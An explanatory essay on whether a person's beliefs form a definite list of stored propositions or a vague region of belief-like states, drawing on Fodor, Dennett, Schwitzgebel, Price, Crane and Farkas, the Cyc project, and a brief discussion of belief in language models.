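# Is belief a definite list of propositions or a fuzzy region of belief-like states? The question in people and in AI systems

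## What it means to ask whether beliefs form a list

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Philosophers use the word more widely than most people do, for religious and political convictions but also for ordinary ones, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. In everyday life, people usually explain what somebody did by citing what she wanted and what she believed. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a belief is, including whether a person has a definite set of beliefs at all.

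*The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas 2022) describes a woman called Sally who is trying to work out what she thinks about the moral status of animals. She knows how farmers treat dairy cows and is certain that cows can suffer, but she cannot accept that a cow's life matters as a person's does, and her children enjoy cheese. She sometimes buys milk from a producer who claims to treat animals well, without looking into the details, but at other times she is too busy or forgets. Her shopping suggests that she doesn't believe it is wrong to buy dairy products. But perhaps she does believe it and likes cheese too much, or perhaps she believes both that it is wrong and that it is "sort of OK", and has never resolved the tension. Crane and Farkas suggest that her state may be a mixture of vague commitment, confusion and weakness of will. If she later concludes that buying dairy is wrong,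 there need not be a fact about whether she discovered what she already believed or made up her mind then.

In *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, Crane (2017) describes the list view as the usual one among philosophers. On this view, each of a person's beliefs has a distinct proposition as its content, and that proposition is what distinguishes it from her other beliefs. If that is right, Sally's beliefs should be countable, at least in principle, and "buying dairy products is wrong" is either among them or not, however hard it may be to find out which.

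On the region view, belief has clear cases but no sharp boundary. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is a clear case. Hunches, wishful thoughts and fantasies are belief-like states, which share some of belief's usual features and lack others. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, wants an account that can describe both the clear cases and those in which a person is somewhere between believing and failing to believe.

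### The terms of the question

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves. He might have said so in Italian, but someone who says it in English today believes the same thing.

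A propositional attitude is the stance a person takes towards a proposition, such as believing, hoping, doubting or fearing. Two people can take different attitudes towards the same proposition, as when one hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and the other doubts it. A report such as "Galileo believes that the earth moves" could therefore be unclear in two places, the verb and the clause after "that".

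A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way when the occasion arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives two examples: salt is soluble even when there is no water around, and a woman who runs a six-minute mile is still a six-minute miler when she is asleep. A standing belief persists in a similar way. Most adults have believed since primary school that 2 + 2 = 4, and they still believe it when they are asleep, though they seldom think about it. A judgement is the conscious event of taking something to be true. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous. He makes a judgement when the thought comes to mind now and then, and he keeps the standing belief after he moves on to another subject.

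Judging that something is true and having a standing belief that it is usually go together. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, for whom they may not. Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will be out of use for a month. He realises at once that he must take another route, but on each of the next two days he finds himself heading for the bridge. Ben certainly made the judgement, but it is much less clear that he had the standing belief.

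Philosophers have long disputed which of the two deserves the name "belief". David Hume, in the *Treatise* of 1739–40, put the conscious event first. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Crane and Farkas, that belief is "something felt by the mind", a feeling that distinguishes judgements from the fictions of the imagination and gives judgements their influence on action. Alexander Bain, writing in 1872, thought that the difference lay in readiness to act. Somebody who believes that a sovereign (a gold coin) is worth twenty shillings will accept the coin in exchange for the shillings. Bain added a qualification that later writers have often needed. A man may be firmly convinced that giving up stimulants would be good for him and still take them, because his desire for present pleasure is stronger. A single action therefore seldom proves or disproves a belief, since what a person does also depends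 on what she wants.

The choice between Hume and Bain affects whether beliefs seem to form a list. A conscious thought tends to have a fairly definite content, so if beliefs are such thoughts, or copies that they leave behind, it is natural to imagine them as separate items. If belief is instead a readiness to act, it involves many tendencies. Gilbert Ryle, whom Schwitzgebel quotes, held that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to say so without hesitation and to object when others deny it, but also to skate warily, to shudder, and to warn other skaters. A person can easily have some of these tendencies and lack the rest. In *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, H. H. Price added that doing nothing can also show a belief, as when a passenger leaves the map unopened because he thinks the car is on the right road. So can hope and fear. Price thought surprise was about the strongest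 evidence, because a person who is astonished to learn that something is false must have believed it, and the degree of her astonishment is a fair guide to how firmly she did.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers and economists often measure it by bets. Suppose a woman thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut. Her credence that it is open is then 3/4, and she should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise.

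### Four things that "fuzzy belief" can mean

People call a belief fuzzy for at least four reasons: the believer has little confidence in it, its content is unclear, it is unclear whether her attitude is belief or something else, or an onlooker cannot tell what she believes. Only unclear content and unclear attitude cast doubt on the view that beliefs form a definite list.

Low confidence does not prevent beliefs from forming a definite list, because the list can include a degree of confidence, or credence, for each proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Jessie, who believes that Stalin began as a Tsarist spy inside the Bolshevik party, which she knows is speculative, that her son is at school, which she takes for granted, and that she is eating a tomato, which she is nearly certain of. These three propositions and their credences still form a definite list. It is harder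 to say how credence relates to outright belief. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, while believing outright that her son is at school with a much lower credence. If so, no fixed credence threshold can pick out what she believes. But her credences and her outright beliefs could still each form a definite list, even if neither can be derived from the other in this way.

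Unclear content is a more serious problem for the list view. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" before she has much idea what a doctor is, and years later she understands the sentence as an adult does. Robert Stalnaker, who took the example from Daniel Dennett, thought it best to say that at some point in between she "sort of" or "half" believes it. On his account, she can then rule out some of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor, and she can rule out more as she learns more. This gradual change is awkward for anyone who thinks beliefs form a list of sentence-like items, because they have to say what is on the list in the meantime. A defender might reply that at each stage the child believes some other proposition with less content. That is possible, but it is hard to see what in a three-year-old's talk and behaviour would single out exactly one.

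A proposition can be clear even when it is unclear whether someone believes it. In his Gifford lecture *Half-Belief*, Price reworked Ryle's example of a child who plays bears. In a well-lit drawing room, the child pretends that the fur rug is a bear and knows that this is a game. Alone on a landing, he begins to feel faintly anxious. In a dark passage, nobody can persuade him that he is safe. His thought that there is a bear in the house stays the same, but his attitude to it changes from make-believe to something very like conviction. Price was unsure whether the child begins to half-believe on the landing or only in the passage. If there is no exact point at which pretence becomes belief, then for some of that time the proposition is neither on the child's list of beliefs nor off it.

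Whether someone believes something is indeterminate, in the sense relevant here, only when the facts themselves fail to settle it, so that even someone who knew everything about the person could not correctly answer yes or no. An observer's ignorance does not make the question indeterminate. Suppose a Muscovite in 1937 thought that Stalin's purges were wrong but kept quiet, so his neighbours could not tell what he believed. He still believed it, and could have said so privately, so their ignorance is compatible with his beliefs forming a definite list.

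The case of the boy on the staircase does not by itself refute the list view. *Industrial grade realism about beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2019) describes defenders of separately stored beliefs as holding that, marginal cases aside, an inner representation of a proposition is either present in a mind or absent from it. Eric Mandelbaum, one of the philosophers described, replied that the summary was fair. A few odd cases therefore do little to weaken the list view. The dispute is over how common they are and whether they call for a different account of ordinary cases. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) had already argued that in-between states of belief are widespread.

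### Half-belief and mild confidence

Price's lecture is the best early argument against treating every unclear case as one of low confidence, for example by saying that Sally is about 50 per cent sure. Price imagines that he has posted a letter and thinks, without being at all sure, that a reply will come by tomorrow morning's post. He says there is nothing "half-ish" about this attitude, because he does not expect the reply in some circumstances and doubt it in others. His mild confidence stays the same all day unless the evidence changes, as it would if he heard that his correspondent was in bed with influenza.

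A half-believer behaves differently. Price's main example is a man who in church on Sunday inwardly assents to what he hears and feels real reverence and contrition, but who seldom prays during the week and does not usually forgive people who have wronged him. Price refuses to call him a hypocrite, because on Sundays he is not pretending. His belief may even look strong at those times, but it is part-time. Other examples are trivial, such as people who hunt through their pockets for a pencil so they can touch wood, or who will not walk under a ladder unless they are about to miss a train. Price concluded that a person drops a half-belief when circumstances change, even though the evidence for the proposition has not changed.

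A sceptic could try to explain the ladder case without half-belief. Perhaps the man has a small, steady credence that ladders bring bad luck. Stepping round one is usually easy, so he does it, but he takes the risk when he would otherwise miss a train. His behaviour would then vary because the stakes change, even though his confidence does not. Price's description contains an answer to this, though he does not present it as one. The man who hurries under the ladder will notice afterwards that he felt no qualms at all, whereas someone taking a small risk to catch a train might be expected to feel at least a twinge. The churchgoer is even harder to explain by stakes, because his inner assent varies as well as his conduct. This reply depends on people's reports of their own feelings, which are not the firmest evidence, but it does show where to look for the difference between half-belief and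 a low credence.

Half-belief also differs from believing half of something. In Price's example, a Christian Communist wholly accepts Marx's economics and wholly rejects his atheism. A list can represent this by including some of Marx's propositions and omitting others. It cannot represent the Sunday believer in this way, because he accepts the same proposition at some times and sets it aside at others.

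Schwitzgebel gives a general reason why a single number misses such cases. A person can have some of the tendencies that make up a belief without the others, in many different combinations that a single scale can't distinguish. He draws an analogy with Tim, a man who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. Nobody could tell from a score of five-sevenths stubborn what to expect of Tim on a Saturday. The list view can still be defended, and Price himself came close to stating the defence when he suggested that a half-believer is to some degree a divided personality, who believes the proposition with one part of his mind, active in some circumstances, and does not believe it with another part. Each part might have its own definite list. Half-belief therefore rules out a single definite list that is in force at all times, but not the possibility that a mind keeps several.

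### Why the question arises for AI systems

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and usually trained further to act as assistants, and they make many assertions. When a person sincerely asserts something, her hearers assume that she judges it to be true and that the judgement reflects a standing belief. Neither assumption is safe with a language model. A reader raised the problem in the comments on *Industrial grade realism about beliefs* in 2019, when GPT-2 was new and could make sense for only two or three sentences at a time. It often contradicted itself, and its answers varied with the wording of the question. The reader wondered whether it had beliefs at all, and added that if it did not, perhaps he had none either, only a propensity to reply in a particular way if asked in the right way. Schwitzgebel answered that the propensity might be enough to count as belief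 in a less demanding sense. GPT-2's lapses are a poor guide to the far more capable systems of 2026, but the two possible standards for belief have not changed. If believing requires a stored item with the right content, researchers have to look for that item inside the network. If believing consists in having certain dispositions, they have to test how consistently the system speaks and acts as though the proposition were true in different circumstances, and they may well find that it does so only in part.

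## The case for beliefs as separate stored items

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the list view its most detailed form. He argued from 1975 onwards that people think in an innate inner language, common to all humans, called the language of thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a person believes a proposition when her mind contains a sentence of this language that expresses it and plays a certain role in her thinking. She need not be aware of the sentence, just as a computer user need not see the machine code.

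### How a stored sentence becomes a belief

A spreadsheet roughly illustrates the mechanism. When somebody types a 4 into cell A1, the computer forms a sentence in its machine language that means "numerical value 4 in cell A1". If one of its rules makes column B twice column A, it then forms another sentence, "numerical value 8 in cell B1", and displays an 8. The rule operates only on the symbols, so the computer doesn't need to understand numbers.

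The encyclopedia then describes an imaginary robot that behaves much like a person and works in the same way. Its memory contains a machine-language sentence that translates as "the chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks which elements make up water, the robot retrieves this sentence, combines it with other relevant ones and produces an answer. Otherwise the sentence stays in memory unused. On this view, a standing belief is a sentence stored in a person's mind in the same way, and a judgement occurs when the mind retrieves and uses it.

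Storage alone doesn't make a sentence a belief, because the robot might store the same words as a line from a play. Philosophers say that a believed sentence is in the "belief box", a metaphor that *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) traces to Stephen Schiffer and, above all, to Fodor. A sentence is in the box when the mind is ready to use it as a premise in reasoning and to rely on it when working out how to get what the person wants.

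Gilbert Harman offered a simple model with two stores, one for beliefs and one for desires. Perception adds sentences to the belief store, needs such as hunger add them to the desire store, and inference can change both. A thirsty woman with "there is beer in the fridge" in her belief store goes to the fridge. If the sentence is only in her desire store, she may go to the shop. The model explains how people can believe, want or doubt the same thing. A store need not be a single place, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum stress that the metaphor leaves open how memory is organised.

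In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, also in *Brainstorms*, 1981), Daniel Dennett discussed Harman's model and gave an example of a stored sentence that is not clearly a belief. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads out that Balzac was married in Berditchev, and the line stuck in Dennett's mind. He never looked it up and would not have called it one of his beliefs, but he would have answered "Berditchev" if somebody had offered him a thousand dollars for the right place. A defender of the belief box can agree that he stored the sentence without believing it, but the sentence would still have guided his action when there was money to gain. If a role in reasoning and action is what makes a stored sentence a belief, and a sentence can play part of that role, then there may be no sharp line between sentences in the box and sentences outside it.

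### Why thoughts would need parts

Fodor's main reason for positing inner sentences was that thoughts seem to have reusable parts. A person can think indefinitely many new thoughts, for example that elephants despise bowling. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Fodor called the first ability productivity and the second systematicity. We would expect both if the mind builds thoughts out of components, as a speaker builds sentences out of words.

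An animal might instead have one inner state that indicates rain and another, sharing no component with the first, that indicates rain with wind. If all beliefs were like that, each new thought would require an entirely new state, and it would be a coincidence that people who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements.

Inference also seems to require that beliefs have parts. Somebody who believes that tigers have stripes, and then learns that the animal in front of her is a tiger, can conclude that it has stripes. The conclusion follows because the idea of a tiger occurs in both premises. If beliefs had no parts, nothing in the two beliefs would link them, and the mind would need a separate rule for every such pair.

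These arguments support the claim that beliefs have parts, but they don't show that the parts combine as words do. Maps can also represent indefinitely many arrangements, and a mapping system that can show the river north of the mountain can normally show the mountain north of the river.

The independence of beliefs is better evidence for sentences in particular. If a person replaces "the peak is 15 km north of the river" with "the peak is 20 km north of the river", none of her other sentences changes until she draws the consequences. This fits the way people often fail to draw them. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Each belief survived alongside the others, although they could not all be true. (An argument of 1990 about neural networks took this independence to be part of the ordinary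 idea of belief and used it to question whether beliefs exist.)

Dennett doubted that beliefs are as independent as this suggests. He imagined a surgeon who can write in the brain's code and inserts "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into Tom, an only child. When a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, he mentions the brother. The friend then asks for the brother's name, and Tom may realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thought that the surgeon had not given Tom a new belief in either case, because doing so would require adding many other beliefs that fitted with it.

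A defender of the list could answer that Tom did have the belief and that it conflicted with his other beliefs, as Lewis's did. But Lewis could say a good deal about Nassau Street, whereas Tom can say nothing about his brother. Together, the examples suggest that a person can hold a belief that conflicts with some related beliefs, but not one that has no related beliefs at all. Defenders of the list can accept this if they stop describing each item as a belief all by itself.

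### What the psychological experiments add

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that stored representations explain findings that dispositions don't. They reject Schwitzgebel's view that believing something is just having enough of the right dispositions. They point out that a disposition does nothing until some event sets it off, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. In their view, the event that causes an action is the activation of a mental representation. They compare dispositions with personality traits. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps to predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink, but it doesn't explain the mechanism that makes him wash them.

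In a 1956 card-sorting experiment, people picked out "spades and clubs" faster and with fewer mistakes than "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although both descriptions cover the same cards. If believing that one's task is to sort these cards were only a readiness to put them in a pile, the wording should make no difference. The difference makes sense if the belief has a form and the form with two negations takes longer to apply. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups had different dispositions, one to sort quickly and the other to sort slowly, but then has to explain why they differed.

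Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) tested inference more directly. They gave people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. People then responded faster to an 8, but a flashed 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3, so a general association between the two numbers can't be the whole explanation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies a logical rule automatically to thoughts of the right form. They also cite semantic priming, in which people who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" as a word faster than they recognise "tree". Priming is good evidence that the mind links concepts, but it provides little evidence about whether each belief has its own stored item.

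Their longest argument concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), participants spent time turning knobs, a very dull task, and then agreed to tell the next participants that it was fun. The experimenters paid some of them 20 dollars for this and others one dollar. Those who got one dollar later said they had liked the task more. The usual explanation is that 20 dollars was reason enough to lie, whereas people who had lied for one dollar could keep thinking well of themselves only by deciding that they had enjoyed the task. In a related experiment, people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked about equally, and later rank the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. People with amnesia who can't remember their first ranking do this too, which suggests that the process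 is unconscious.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use dissonance to explain one of Schwitzgebel's examples. A mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels dread when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is unusually harsh about a friend whose child smokes it. Schwitzgebel counts her as in between believing and not believing. On their account, she has stored the belief that her son smokes and the belief that he doesn't in separate compartments of memory. The clash makes her uncomfortable, and she relieves the discomfort by criticising her friend. They treat Ben, the driver who kept heading for the closed bridge, as having stored the right belief but failed to retrieve it. They make the same distinction for someone slowly forgetting a name, who may still recognise it when he can't recall it, so the name can remain in memory while becoming harder to retrieve.

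These explanations are more specific than saying that the mother partly believes, and psychologists can test some of them, but the evidence for them is uneven. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a large replication in which students wrote essays against their own views, and freedom to refuse did not make the difference that dissonance theory predicts. Even if the classic results hold, they show only that people have lasting attitudes that interact unconsciously. Festinger and Carlsmith's participants rated how much they had enjoyed the task, and a rating that moves along a scale doesn't look much like a stored sentence that is either present or absent. Crane wrote in 2017 that forty years of psychology and neuroscience had not discovered anything like a language of thought.

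Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also accept that their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". If memory contains several compartments that work unconsciously, people will often be wrong about what they believe, and a simple yes or no to whether someone believes something will often mislead. On their theory, a person has a definite list of beliefs, but it may be very different from the one the person would give if asked.

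### Cyc, a machine that holds a list

People can build a machine whose memory is a list of sentences, even though nobody can read such a list directly from a human memory. The best-known attempt is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Over several decades, he and his staff wrote millions of statements in a formal language, many of them too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. A program called an inference engine derives further statements from these.

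Cyc has several of the advantages one would expect from Fodor's picture. An engineer can check whether a statement is stored and can correct a false one without retraining anything. When Cyc derives a wrong answer, she can follow the derivation line by line and find the premise that caused the error.

Cyc's weaknesses were in how its list of statements was written and used. People had to write the statements by hand, and there were always more to write. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, recounts how Cyc handled a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a statement that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred-while-shaving as a single thing that included the razor, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Every statement it used was reasonable, but it lacked the sense of relevance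 that would have stopped a child from asking.

Lenat's team also stopped trying to keep the whole store consistent and divided it into contexts, so that "Dracula is a vampire" could hold in one and "there are no vampires" in another. These contexts resemble the separate compartments that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute to people, although Lenat's team adopted them for engineering reasons. Cyc's troubles show that a long list of true statements can fall well short of common sense. Human beliefs could still be stored sentences, since people acquire their beliefs very differently.

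### How many beliefs does a person have?

If beliefs are separate items, we should be able to count them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence. Dennett replied that this was much too low if every belief needs its own element. Most people believe that salt is not sugar, that it isn't green, that it goes well with eggs, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. Simple sums alone supply an endless number of beliefs, too many for a brain to store separately.

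The standard answer is that people store a limited core of beliefs and derive the rest. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets doesn't need separate entries for "there are fewer than ten planets" and "there are fewer than eleven planets". Philosophers call the stored beliefs core or explicit, and the others derived, implicit or tacit.

Suppose Maria has learnt how ten parcels compare in size. She has stored nine sentences: parcel 1 is bigger than parcel 2, parcel 2 is bigger than parcel 3, and so on. Ten parcels make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and she can work out which parcel is bigger in every pair by using the rule that if x is bigger than y and y is bigger than z, then x is bigger than z. The share of comparisons she needs to store gets smaller as the number of parcels grows. A hundred parcels make 4,950 pairs but need only 99 stored sentences.

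Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would presumably say that Maria has nine beliefs about the parcels, because they hold that a person literally believes only what she has stored. On that view, she doesn't yet believe that parcel 1 is bigger than parcel 10, even though she would never try to fit parcel 1 inside parcel 10. If she instead believes whatever follows from what she has stored, she has 45 beliefs. But by that standard, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already believes every theorem that follows from them, including those that no mathematician has proved.

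Dennett and others have suggested, as a compromise, that a person also believes what she can swiftly derive from her explicit beliefs. Maria needs one application of the rule to compare parcels 1 and 3, and eight to compare parcels 1 and 10. If only one-step derivations count as swift, she has 17 beliefs about the pairs. The total rises to 24 if two steps are allowed, 30 if three are, and 45 only if eight are. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so no fact about Maria determines which of these numbers is right.

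Even the number nine depends on how she stored the information. She could have memorised each parcel's place in the order, which takes ten sentences and determines the order of the same 45 pairs. She might also have stored any of the other 36 comparisons as well as the original nine. There are 2<sup>36</sup> ways to do that, nearly 69 billion, and all lead to the same 45 conclusions. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, add that a mind with separate compartments may hold several copies of one belief, so anyone counting beliefs would also have to decide whether to count copies or contents.

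Crane, who uses the counting problem to argue against the list view, says that nobody has produced even a vague criterion for separating core beliefs from derived ones, and he cites Dennett's paper in support. Ease of access doesn't work as a criterion, because anyone asked whether some houses are bigger than others will agree at once but is unlikely to have stored that sentence beforehand.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose measuring reaction times, because retrieving a stored belief should, other things being equal, take less time than inferring a new one. They concede that other things are often not equal, since an old password may be slower to retrieve than the answer to an easy question one has never considered. Reaction times are therefore evidence about what is in the core, but they don't define it. The lack of a definition is less damaging than Crane suggests, because there may be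 a fact about what Maria has stored even if nobody can reliably discover it.

The parcels also show how the test could produce evidence against a stored list. If Maria has stored nine sentences and works along the chain, she should take longest to compare parcels 1 and 10. In 1972 the psychologist George Potts had people read descriptions of four-term orderings and found that they did better on the distant pairs, which they had to infer, than on the neighbouring pairs they had read about. That is hard to explain if they were retrieving sentences and chaining them, but much easier if they had arranged the items along something like a line, on which widely separated points are easy to tell apart.

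Dennett's own argument against the core was about the machinery that draws the conclusions. Maria's nine sentences produce no further beliefs until something applies the rule about bigger things. If she stores the rule as a tenth sentence, she needs a way to recognise when it is relevant and what follows from it. If that too consists of stored sentences, she needs a further way to use those, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll had made the same point about logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Dennett concluded that the brain must hold at least some information in a form other than sentences.

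Fodor's followers can accept that conclusion, because the spreadsheet in the earlier example applies its doubling rule without looking up instructions for doing so. The regress is therefore compatible with stored beliefs, but even a complete list of them would leave out part of what a believer knows. A child who adds correctly in either order has grasped that the order makes no difference, although she may be unable to state this or even understand the statement.

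Some apparent beliefs are neither in the core nor derivable from it. Dennett described a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early. Its programmers never wrote "get the queen out early", and the rule doesn't follow from anything they did write. The habit results from many separate strategies working together. Few philosophers would say that the program literally has a belief about its queen, but a person could show the same kind of steady pattern in her conduct, and her friends might well call it a belief. A defender of the list can deny that it is one, though this departs somewhat from ordinary usage. If the defender accepts that the pattern alone makes it a belief, she concedes that a person can believe something without storing it, and she can no longer use the list to explain what believing is.

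## The case against a list, and belief as a map or a worldview

If a person can believe something she hasn't stored, something other than a stored item must make it true that she believes it. Crane thinks her whole outlook on the world does this, and that each of her beliefs need not have its own inner state. His first reason for giving up the list is that beliefs are hard to count. He also discusses cases in which people ascribe a belief without hesitation but find it hard to say exactly what the believer believes.

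In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat up a tree and stands at the bottom, barking. Most people would agree with Malcolm that the dog believes the cat went up the tree. But people think of trees as living things that grow and reproduce, and the dog presumably has no such ideas. If its belief is a relation to one exact proposition, there should be an answer to whether that proposition is about trees in our sense. Crane says that the dog does have this belief, because it explains why the dog waits there, but that the words we use to report the belief need not capture how the dog thinks of trees.

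A defender of the list could reply that the dog has a concept for which English has no word, perhaps of tall things that cats climb. Experimenters could partly test this by seeing what the dog does at a telegraph pole. Crane doubts that there is always one exact content. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, and a researcher might report that some other call means "this predator or that one". She would be reporting only that either animal sets off the call, and the monkey would not have settled on a vaguer meaning. How precise her description should be depends on what she wants to explain.

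Alice, Bert and Carol are standing on Westminster Bridge, looking at the Houses of Parliament, and all three believe this is the British Parliament. Alice is an expert on the constitution. Bert, who grew up in the United States, uses "British" to mean "English" and thinks he is looking at the English Parliament. Carol does not distinguish parliament from government, and thinks the government is based there. They would draw very different conclusions from what they believe, so it is puzzling how they can all be in the same belief state.

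Defenders of the list view can reasonably reply that the building itself fixes what the belief is about, whatever else each of the three people thinks about it. Crane says such replies have their own problems, but he gives a quite similar explanation, that ascribing the belief is useful because it picks out which building they have in mind. The example shows that people who believe the same proposition can have very little else in common, but not that any of the three lacks a definite belief.

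A case that Crane borrows from Dennett is more troubling for the list view. Sam, an art critic, praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Love may have blinded him to their faults, or he may see the faults and pretend out of loyalty. Dennett argued that even reading Sam's brain might not settle the matter. Even if Sam's last thought on his deathbed was that he had fathered a great artist, he could still have been deceiving himself. Crane adds that the organisers of a major prize ask Sam to nominate the ten best young artists in complete secrecy, and he leaves out his son. Sam may not believe in his son's talent, or he may believe in it but be too scrupulous to help him anonymously. Crane concludes that it may be indeterminate whether Sam believes that his son is a great artist, because the facts about Sam's state of mind, though plentiful, are too complicated and inconsistent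 to support a yes or no answer.

The deathbed thought cannot establish this by itself, because a single judgement may be poor evidence about a definite belief. Crane needs the stronger claim that all Sam's tendencies together, including those nobody will observe, do not favour one answer. Majeed notes in *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality* that Crane does not argue for this kind of indeterminacy but treats it as a fact that a theory of belief should explain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably deny this indeterminacy and say that Sam has stored two conflicting beliefs in separate compartments. Their answer would be more convincing if there were evidence for the compartments other than the conflict they are meant to explain.

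### One worldview and many models of it

Crane calls a person's entire unconscious picture of how things are her worldview. It is a network of all the dispositions connected with what she believes, and no single part of it has to be a particular belief, such as the belief that Parliament is on the Thames. Someone who ascribes that belief to her uses a proposition to model part of her worldview.

A model in this sense is something simpler or more familiar that scientists use to understand something else. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system to show how electrons are related to the nucleus. The comparison leaves out a great deal, but atoms are real and it describes something about them. Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, claims that belief likewise involves a psychological reality, and that propositions are a way of describing it.

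Propositions make good models because people already understand how they relate to one another. "Scotland should be an independent country" entails that some countries should be independent, so anyone who thinks Fiona believes the first will expect her to believe the second. If she has never drawn that conclusion, they can revise the description, much as a scientist revises a model that left out friction. Crane also borrows the philosopher Robert Cummins's comparison with a newspaper editorial, to which a reader can correctly attribute a point of view even if no sentence in it states that view.

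The same paper applies the idea to the brain. In one picture of a domino, some of the spots look like hollows and others like bumps. When the picture is turned upside down, the hollows look like bumps and the bumps like hollows. The neuroscientist Chris Frith explained this by a rule in the brain that light usually comes from above, so a hollow is dark at the top and a bump is dark at the bottom. Crane thinks the processes in the visual system resemble an inference from this rule closely enough for the rule to help scientists predict what people will see, but he does not think the rule is written anywhere in the brain.

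If propositions are models, it becomes less clear what people do when they work out what they believe. In a passage that Crane and Farkas quote, the philosopher John Searle describes the usual picture, in which unconscious states are like fish that have the same shape deep in the sea as above the surface. On that picture, discovering a belief is different from forming one. This fits some cases, such as when someone who knows German tries to remember the word for "hope" and comes up with *Hoffnung*, which she already knew.

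When a person asks herself what she thinks about a hard moral or political question, she may find only vague and conflicting tendencies, and she then has to choose words for them. Crane argues that the words she chooses partly describe her state of mind but can also make it definite, because once she has told herself that something is wrong, she will tend to speak and act accordingly. Crane and Farkas accept that there are facts about which dispositions she had beforehand, but deny that these facts must settle whether she already believed her conclusion.

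### Beliefs and desires in a swamp

In 2017, Crane still separated belief from desire and limited the worldview to what a person takes to be true. Crane and Farkas drop this restriction. Even taken together, Sally's dispositions may not settle whether she keeps buying dairy products because she thinks it acceptable, because she likes cheese too much to stop, or because she does not care enough about cows. If she finally says she does not really believe animals matter enough for her to change her habits, she gives her state a definite content and, by calling it a belief, a definite attitude. Crane and Farkas think both are simplifications, and what lies beneath consciousness need not already be divided into beliefs and desires.

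Desire is perhaps an easier example. A person wants something to drink but is not sure what. She tries one drink and is still unsatisfied, then tries another and feels that this was what she had wanted all along. She may have wanted that drink from the start, or she may have had a vaguer desire that it happened to satisfy. Crane and Farkas say there need not be a fact about which of these is true.

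Crane and Farkas use this to criticise how other philosophers treat people whose conduct does not match what they say. A man who regularly invites men rather than women to conferences may believe that women are less able, or he may just prefer men's company. Crane and Farkas complain that philosophers look for a belief here, or invent a similar state such as Tamar Gendler's "alief", when ordinary likes and dislikes would explain the behaviour. They add that the difference matters in practice, because evidence and argument can change a belief but may do little to change a taste.

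That remark also limits how often the question can lack an answer. If good evidence about women's abilities would change whom the man invites, his state responds to evidence, which favours calling it a belief. If such evidence would make no difference, that favours calling it a preference. Some people will respond a little both to evidence and to appeals to their tastes, and for them the question may have no answer. But there are probably fewer such people than people whose motives we merely do not know.

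W. V. Quine popularised the image of a web of belief. Crane and Farkas think that a web, with its knots and threads, is too tidy, and propose a swamp instead. A swamp has no clear edges, and its boundaries shift over time. Some things float near the surface and come out easily, while others lie at the bottom, tangled up with roots and rubbish, and pulling them out may break them or disturb what lies around them. This image fits Sally much better than it fits someone who goes to the fridge for a beer. Crane and Farkas accept that in much of mental life people's conscious judgements, standing states and behaviour fit together quite well, although in many cases they don't. They therefore need to explain why ascribing beliefs predicts behaviour so well if the mind is a swamp.

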